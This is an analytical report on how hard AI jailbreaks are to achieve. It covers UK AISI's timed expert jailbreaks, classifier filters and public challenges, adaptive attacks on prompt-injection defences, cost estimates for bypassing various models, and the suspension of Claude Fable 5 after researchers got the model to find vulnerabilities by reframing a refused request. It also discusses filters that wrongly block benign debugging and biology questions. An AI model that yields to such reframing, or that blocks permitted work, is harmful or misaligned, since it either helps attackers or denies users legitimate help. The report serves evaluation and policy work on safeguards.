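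Planned attacks differ from acts in a crisis. Many people with a passing impulse would drop out before the two-week minimum in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Those who remain resemble the Rotterdam traffickers more than the people Seiden followed. Planners can still be deterred by delay, and a group with limited money and patience may abandon a project that becomes too slow. But a group that expects an equally capable open model within months can also wait for it, as some offenders waited out patrols. There is especially little evidence about the most dangerous planners. CREST lists terrorism among the crimes for which the gaps in research on changed targets, changed tactics and newly recruited perpetrators matter most.

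## How hard refusals and filters are to get past

A safeguard stops people only if getting past it takes more effort than they are willing to make. Researchers can measure that effort by asking skilled people to attack a model and timing them. AISI has done this with leading models from several companies.

### From minutes to hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the first model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second search took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop something similar.

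The expert succeeded both times, though. By the end of 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and its published results since then have continued the pattern. In spring 2026 it built one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including long tasks that the model carries out by itself. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

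OpenAI describes a similar sequence in its safety report on GPT-5.6. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expects that further testing would turn up more.

| Model tested | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
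| Another, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | Often a matter of hours, in every round |

The last three rows cover hacking, which developers defend against less well than biology, so they don't prove that progress has stopped. AISI also had help with GPT-5.6 that no criminal would get. Its testers could read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and learn at once which filter had caught them, while an outsider usually sees only a refusal.

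The newest results are better for the defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests by four private red-teaming firms, none of which found a jailbreak that both made the model give forbidden help and left it able to do the work. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacking software, and then added protections against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this type.

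Models do not become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer puts into defences.

### Better protection for biology

AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other purposes than for biological misuse. One reason is that developers build some filters to cover only one subject. Another is that refusing the most dangerous biology requests inconveniences far fewer honest users than refusing questions about hacking.

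For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast filter to decide whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking, and a slower AI model then decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI reports that this system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the dangerous hacking cases in a set of deliberately difficult examples. It missed almost four times as large a share of the hacking cases as of the biology cases. Neither figure measures how often the system fails on ordinary traffic, which contains few cases this hard.

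Even in biology, better protection has a downside. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor with requests it thought a model should refuse and others it thought were harmless.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests: answered | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra answered 17.1 per cent of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, about half of Sol's 33.8 per cent, but false positives rose from 1 to 4.7 per cent. Some of the unwanted answers may do little harm, since SecureBio noted in its test of Sol that the risk varies a good deal between answers.

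AISI found gaps within subjects as well. Some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak, presumably because nobody had thought to cover them.

### Filters trained on written rules

Much of the improvement in biology followed the arrival of better filters, and Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. They learn from examples that an AI model writes from a set of rules, or "constitution". The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic varies the examples so that the filters learn to recognise a subject in many forms, and adds a lot of harmless text so that they learn what not to block. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

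Anthropic trained two filters in this way, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer. The answer filter defeats many common universal jailbreaks, because a disguised question may still lead to a recognisable answer. The request filter catches attempts to get round the answer filter.

Anthropic built a more practical version of its filters because the one that 183 testers had failed to break with a single jailbreak was too strict for ordinary use. In an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against a Claude model without the new filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The new filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

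In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this version for a week. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, another used something close to one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

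The challenge supports both sides of the argument. Participants took less than a week to get past filters that stopped about 95 per cent of the jailbreaks that had previously worked. But they spent more than 900 hours between them for each person who finished, and on a commercial service their failed attempts would have given the developer a great deal to investigate. AISI's figure of seven hours is much lower partly because it measures one specialist's successful effort, whereas the 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed.

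The 2026 successor is mainly cheaper and less intrusive. The earlier output filter judged an answer without seeing the question, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent on its own. Anthropic's new filter reads both together. To save money, a light check screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. The light check uses internal signals that the model already computes while writing its answer.

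| | First practical version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Human testing | 3,700 hours (public challenge) | 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1, plus a borderline case | 0 |

Out of a million harmless requests, the filters would wrongly block about 3,800 at the old rate and 500 at the new one. The last row is weaker evidence of progress than the first two because the two groups of testers had different skills and the second group spent less than half as many hours testing.

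The successor appeared in January 2026. In February UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert time are a less useful measure against such a tool, because it can run unattended. However, it sets off many flags during its search, so a developer can detect it by looking across many requests, even if a filter that judges each request separately can't stop it.

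### Old attacks and new defences

Developers often test a safeguard against a fixed list of known jailbreaks. A developer can get a nearly perfect score by training its model on these attacks or similar ones, but that score doesn't show how well the safeguard would resist a determined actor, who will look at the new defence and try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recently published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack an AI system. In the original tests, the success rate of attacks had been near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Human attackers recruited through a competition did better still. One of the researchers, Sander Schulhoff, argues that commercial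 guardrails do not work, and these results are evidence for his view.

The study is weaker evidence against layered defence than those numbers suggest. It mostly tested one defence at a time, and nobody closed the researchers' accounts when an attack failed. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences tested. The study does show that a safeguard's score in its developer's tests against old attacks is poor evidence of how well it will resist new ones.

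*aiXamine* (2026) found the same gap in commercial models. It scored each model out of 100 on two fixed sets of jailbreaks and on an attack that adapts to the model's replies.

| Model | First fixed set | Second fixed set | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |

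The top four models score within five points of each other on the first fixed set, but up to 76 points apart on the adaptive attack. A buyer who saw only the first set's scores would think Grok 4.1 was as safe as Claude 4.5.

Two Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba had the highest scores in the comparison, with 98 and 99 on the adaptive attack. But they are open-weight models, so an attacker can simply remove the refusals. A jailbreak test measures how well refusals hold while they are in place, which matters much more for a hosted model.

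### Differences between developers

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four developers' leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It broke publicly known jailbreaks into components and recombined them, first at random and then with an expert choosing the combinations. The test requests were about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these subjects.

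| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, out of 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of random combinations worked universally, compared with 77 per cent of those that experts chose. Against the two strongest models, the experts did no better than chance. Biology was again an exception to the general weakness. The experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in the previous version of Grok but none in Grok 4.5, while most other subjects stayed as exposed or became more so.

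The dollar figures are the cost of a search with FAR.AI's own tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns against reading them as market prices. But some of the components came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. A novice could therefore make some progress against the weaker models without inventing anything.

Timm and colleagues' zeros are only for attacks that don't adapt to the model under test. AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round. The results are compatible because OpenAI had worked to fix those jailbreaks before the launch and AISI had privileged access. Together, they mean that a model can withstand 1,500 ready-made attacks and still be jailbroken within hours by specialists who adapt theirs. Someone had also reportedly got past Fable's guardrails soon after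 its release in June.

For a person choosing among models, the one with the weakest safeguards matters most. If he fails with Fable 5 but Grok 4.5 is good enough for his purpose, Anthropic's filters have delayed him a little and cost him perhaps $58.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found an equally wide spread with less extreme requests. They work at the Media Ecosystem Observatory and a related centre at McGill University, and they based their tests on C-34, a Canadian bill that would regulate chatbots. An AI model played a determined user over several turns of conversation. It pursued ten harmful aims, such as encouraging self-harm in children or inciting violence, in both English and French, with up to three attempts at each. A second AI model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific they were, with refusals scoring 0. A score of at least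 0.75 counted as a success for the attacker.

Of 420 attacks, 145 (35 per cent) succeeded. Success rates differed so much between products that the average leaves out most of what matters. Steel and colleagues tested most of the products both through the public app and through the interface that other companies use to build on the model.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, developer interface | 2% |
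| Meta AI, public app | 5% |
| ChatGPT, public app | 38% |
| ChatGPT, developer interface | 62% |
| Gemini, developer interface | 62% |
| Gemini, public app | 67% |

Meta's low figure came from a filter that blocked requests before the model could answer. ChatGPT's app was harder to get past than its developer interface, but the two ran different models, so extra safeguards may not explain the gap. Gemini's app appeared to add no protection. Language usually made little difference, though attempts on one Gemini model succeeded 77 per cent of the time in English and 47 per cent in French.

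Each of these figures comes from a small number of conversations. Claude Haiku's 2 per cent was one success in 60, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent, but no plausible error would explain the gap with Gemini. More seriously, the audit did not measure false positives, so a product that refused everything would have come first. Steel and colleagues left them out deliberately, reasoning that companies already lose customers when their products refuse too much.

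The requests also required less expertise than a weapons project. A user could probably write hateful propaganda without a model, but may not be able to produce a good answer about a pathogen. ChatGPT's poor result is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards against weapons misuse, which Timm and colleagues found to be strong in a later model. Developers seem to have concentrated on the rarest and worst harms and guarded less against more common ones.

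A model's age also matters, because a company may keep selling an old version after improving the new one. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit sexual content, which Anthropic's rules prohibit, in 10 out of 10 direct requests. A researcher reportedly raised the problem and received only automated replies. The model remained available and handled about 1.17 million requests on one day in August 2026.

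This evidence is thin because Scott's short news brief does not name the researcher or describe the test, which involved only ten requests. The test also concerned sexual content, so it is not evidence of whether the same model would help with a weapon. If the report is accurate, though, the weakness was worse than a jailbreak, because users only had to ask. More generally, judging a company by its latest release can be misleading, because a person refused by the new model can often select an old one from the same menu.

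### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

Some jailbreaks make a model much less capable, as Anthropic's early testers found, but the best ones seem to reduce its capability little or not at all. AISI reports that when it used universal jailbreaks to extract forbidden information, the model's answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

OpenAI measured the loss directly. It used over 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, the test of finding known software flaws. Each task could involve hundreds of steps.

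| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards as they first stood | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI's fixes | 0% |

The jailbroken model kept almost all of its skill. The difference came from blocking, which interrupted most tasks before they were finished. The final result of zero applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied and fixed, and AISI found other jailbreaks.

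These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because an expert who finds that one jailbreak makes the answers worse will discard it and look for another. A novice who copies a jailbreak from a forum may not notice the difference. Loss of quality is therefore a more reliable obstacle for novices, who are already easier to stop than experts.

The difficulty also depends on whether the jailbreak is universal. OpenAI expects that if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each step of a hacking project, the model's work will get worse and the attacker's costs will rise exponentially. A universal jailbreak avoids both problems.

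AISI cautions that its timings measure how long it took to make a model comply with forbidden requests, and that compliance alone doesn't show that a novice could understand the answer or carry it out.

### What "91.5 per cent refused" means

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, with its filters as a further layer of protection. The percentages depend on which attacks are in the set. OpenAI builds such tests from prompts designed to break earlier models, so Sol's 59 per cent does not show how often it refuses criminals in actual use.

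Whether it helps to keep trying depends on what the remaining 8.5 per cent represents. If every attempt has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, more attempts make success more likely. But if 8.5 per cent of the methods work every time and the others never do, a person who knows only one method gains nothing by repeating it.

| Attempts | Every attempt has an 8.5% chance | One method, which either always works or never does |
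|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 8.5% |
| 30 | 93% | 8.5% |

A safeguard with the same published percentage could therefore fail against nearly every patient attacker or stop more than nine in ten of them. In the second case, though, anyone who finds a working method can share it. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a more informative test. An automated attacker gets n attempts and adapts after each reply, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. The pass rate can only fall or stay level as n grows, and how fast it falls shows how much persistence helps. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure. The test leaves out filters and bans, so it probably understates how well the complete system resists misuse, although a human expert may be more inventive than the automated attacker.

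The success rate can also depend on whether people or attempts are counted. With Anthropic's first practical filters, 4.4 per cent of automated attempts succeeded, but only 1.2 per cent of the 339 people in the public challenge got all eight required answers. Many more of them would have counted as successful if the task had been to get a single answer.

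## Whether one jailbreak means a safeguard has failed: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading model, went off the market for 19 days after the US government acted on a single reported jailbreak. The model's filters were unusually strict, and testers hired to attack them had not found a universal jailbreak. The dispute that followed was about how much a jailbreak has to unlock before it counts as a safeguard failure.

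### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, while a small group of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer, for defensive work. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, explains that when Fable's filters caught a request about hacking, chemistry, biology or copying the model's abilities, they passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first days even the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters.

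The next steps are known mainly from press reports. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had written a report on a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Uren, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the risk of a jailbreak with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release and that the company had declined.

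On Friday evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone but kept its other models available. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

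### The case for acting

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Commentators have explained the concern more fully. In a podcast cited by Uren, James Wilson of the security news company Risky Business points out that the whole release plan relied on the filters. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given any customer the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above those of any other model and all but the most skilled people. An official who took that seriously and then heard from Amazon that the filters had a gap had reason to worry about how wide it was.

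But the order addressed that worry poorly. It divided users by nationality, so its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had most of what a jailbreak of Fable could unlock. Defenders in the United States lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer.

Some critics doubted that the motive was technical at all. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, said that the administration had been willing to loosen other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that in 2025 the administration had scrapped a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-team results. Those results would have helped officials judge Amazon's report.

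Uren criticises both sides. He thinks a decision this large should follow a formal assessment, not a phone call from a rival's chief executive. He also thinks Anthropic brushed officials off when it could simply have agreed to re-examine its filters.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest outside description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She is independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic chose her and showed her the paper privately. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but co-operated when they framed the task differently. They then needed several manual steps to turn its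 output into scripts for testing repairs.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. But Kahn notes that the model has to find a flaw before it can help with it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mostly matches her account but adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. For this kind of help, s in the formula for people stopped was therefore close to 1, and even a perfect filter on Fable would have stopped almost nobody.

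That comparison gives little evidence of how far a strong model could go, because Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and weak models can pass such a test. To learn whether the jailbreak also released Fable's rarer abilities, someone would have to try it on code whose flaws other models miss and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but doesn't report any trial on harder code in its post.

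### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google signed within days. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly. They also argued that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code in much the same way.

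According to Moussouris, her fellow signers had not read Amazon's paper. Their letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models, but not of whether Amazon's findings are correct.

The letter also went further than Anthropic did, describing Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic calls Mythos 5 better at this than any other model. If the signers are right, a universal jailbreak of Fable would have added little to what attackers could already get, and Anthropic had less reason to keep Mythos 5 from the public. But a universal jailbreak would have been serious if Anthropic is right, and the argument for lifting the controls then depended on the actual jailbreak being narrow.

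### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was harmless depends on how it sets its filters. It sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent. The company calls these blocked but harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and that requests become dangerous at 70. If the filter blocks everything from 70 upwards, a disguise that lowers the score by ten points will get a dangerous request rated 75 through. If the filter blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same disguise works only for requests rated between 40 and 50, which are harmless. To get the request rated 75 through, the attacker would have to lower its score by more than 35 points. However, the stricter filter also blocks every harmless request between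 40 and 70.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak on this basis. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the margin, or slightly beyond it into ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June as minor.

A wide margin makes the number of jailbreaks a misleading measure of safety. A model with no margin would have answered Amazon's requests straight away, leaving the researchers no bypass to report. Anthropic said other public models found the flaws without a bypass. A government that recalls a model after any bypass would therefore be hardest on the developers that block the most.

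The argument's weakness is that the developer decides where the margin ends. In July, after the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's hacking filters should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malicious software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
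| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malicious code | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of what Moussouris describes fits the two lower-risk categories, but the code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place in them. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It makes an exception for finding flaws when other models can do the same, but states none for exploits. By that list, one of Amazon's results seems to have gone past the margin, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

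### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

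Anthropic concedes that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, the kind of problem Moussouris had warned of, but it gave no figure for the increase. Debugging is on the company's own list of benign uses, so the filter is blocking more work that it was never meant to stop. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and said that bugs do not disappear just because a model has become worse at finding them.

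The new filter's benefit is harder to see. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. An attacker looking for the flaws in Amazon's report may therefore lose little more than a few seconds. The filter would matter more if the technique also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, because the attacker would then get Opus's help instead of Fable's. Without a trial on harder code, outsiders can't tell how much the fix improved security and how much it only helped get the model back.

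The 99 per cent also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, not to the next one.

### A scale for severity

During the suspension, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the system it is based on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

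The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
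| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

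If the capability gain is zero, the rater assigns CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which the rater can raise but not lower. The rater might raise it, for example, because one output revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no quick fix exists.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have given an attacker a way into a great many systems. If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, its level would fall to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

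On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0. It would have scored high on some other axes, since the technique was simple and the press had made it public within days, but a zero on the first axis, capability gain, overrides them. A rater who scored that axis even slightly above zero would have had to count the other scores, and could have reached a much more serious level. The grade therefore depends heavily on one comparison between models, which in this case Anthropic carried out itself.

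### Testing the scale

Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because the scale it drafted would rate the finding that cost it 19 days of sales as merely informational. Its limited argument, that a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does not justify a recall, is still sound, and the open letter's signers made the same argument separately. Amazon's part in the drafting and the rule that discretion can only raise a level also reduce the concern about self-interest.

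Who scores a jailbreak matters more than how the scale is worded. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave complains that companies listen to outsiders who report jailbreaks but dispute the severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has a stake too, but also long experience of reporting jailbreaks. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks could use the scale to win these disputes. An outside body with access to several companies' models, such as CAISI, could run the comparison needed to score the first axis.

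A jailbreak of a strong model also matters less as cheaper models improve. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. On that forecast, a jailbreak rated critical in June could be rated informational by Christmas. Uren thought open-weight equivalents of Mythos 5 were a year or two away.

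A low score is right for a developer deciding what to fix first, since a fix stops few people once they can get equal help elsewhere. It could mislead a government tracking the total danger, because each new jailbreak may score low against rival models while the small increases in risk add up and attackers as a group grow steadily more capable. The developer's own products can also lower the score. Of the eight models Anthropic named as able to reproduce the exploit demonstration, five were its own.

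How serious a jailbreak looks also depends on whether raters compare it with what rival models can do with their safeguards working or with what they can do once jailbroken. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. If raters count what those models can do once jailbroken, weak safeguards at one company will make jailbreaks at every other company look less serious.

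The first axis may also undervalue help for beginners. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak speeds up experts or "only help[s] novices", and gives the top score only for expert-level output or a large gain to experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners carry out routine attacks could score below one that helped a few specialists, even though safeguards stop novices more often than anyone else. In SecurityBrief New Zealand's more generous reading, the draft also counts large savings in the expertise, time or resources an attack needs.

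### Since July

Fable 5's safeguards withstood the ready-made attacks in FAR.AI's July test. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, to collect reports of possible jailbreaks that get Fable to help with hacking. It also said it would staff its main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August, describes changes to filters that had sent many legitimate biology questions to a weaker model. When it launched Fable, Anthropic expected the filters to catch legitimate questions and accepted this because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

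Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, in the style of CVSS. The scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared standard would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering measure after an embarrassing report. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so these companies would still write the rules for grading jailbreaks of their own models.

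## Whether usage terms, identity checks and bans keep people out

People can get prohibited help from a model without a jailbreak. Some ignore the rules because nobody enforces them, some open a new account after a ban, and some borrow access from someone the developer trusts. Usage terms, bans and identity checks are meant to prevent this, but all three work only if the developer can trace use of its model to a particular person.

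### Usage terms in court

Most large developers forbid using their models for crime, harassment and impersonation, among other things. Someone who ignores these terms risks losing their account and, in theory, being sued. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that developers could often win such lawsuits under US law.

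Henderson and Lemley start with copyright, because software companies normally use it to enforce licences. Copying a program without permission is illegal, and the company gives permission only on certain conditions, so a customer who breaks them can become an infringer. But the company has to own a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone owns one in a model's weights. US copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

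Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights differ from compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect compiled software by copyright even though no programmer types it, but Henderson and Lemley point out that it is a translation of code somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A developer could instead claim copyright in its training data, but it took most of that data from other people's websites. It would also have to argue that the model contains the data, which authors and artists suing AI companies are trying to prove.

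Usage terms can bind people as a contract even without copyright. Most US courts hold visitors to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, and a developer that makes users click to accept easily meets that standard. However, a contract binds only the people who entered into it, so it doesn't bind someone who downloads a stranger's copy of a model with the licence missing. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that create a private form of copyright where federal law gives none. A California judge rejected the social network X's claims against Bright Data on this ground in 2024, after Bright Data had copied public posts and sold them.

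Henderson and Lemley think terms against harmful uses would survive such a challenge more often than terms that forbid customers from training competing models. A rule against impersonation, for example, protects people's privacy as well as restricting copying. The terms that matter for misuse are therefore more likely to survive than the article's title suggests.

A developer that proves a breach may still gain little, because it will struggle to quantify its own loss when the victim was someone else, and the user may have no money. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the main federal anti-hacking law has not covered people who have lawful access to a system and merely break its rules. Henderson and Lemley argue that someone who strips the safety filter from a lawfully downloaded image model therefore hasn't hacked anything. Developers also have a reason to avoid a test case. They train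 their models on material from other websites, possibly violating some sites' terms, so a ruling that strengthened such terms would help the people suing them.

### Responsible AI Licences

Responsible AI Licences, of which the OpenRAIL family is the best known, let anyone download, alter and share a model but list forbidden uses. People who share the model are supposed to pass the list on. The developer's legal power to enforce the list depends on a copyright that may not exist. The weights also reach people who never accepted the licence, and the developer has no account to close when someone breaks the terms.

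Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion and similar image models prohibit sexual images made without the subject's consent. People made such images anyway, and no developer had sued any of them when Henderson and Lemley wrote. The San Francisco city attorney sued websites that used open models to make such images, but under a California statute that doesn't depend on anyone having accepted a licence. In 2023, Meta tried to remove unofficial copies of its Llama model from the internet with copyright notices, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

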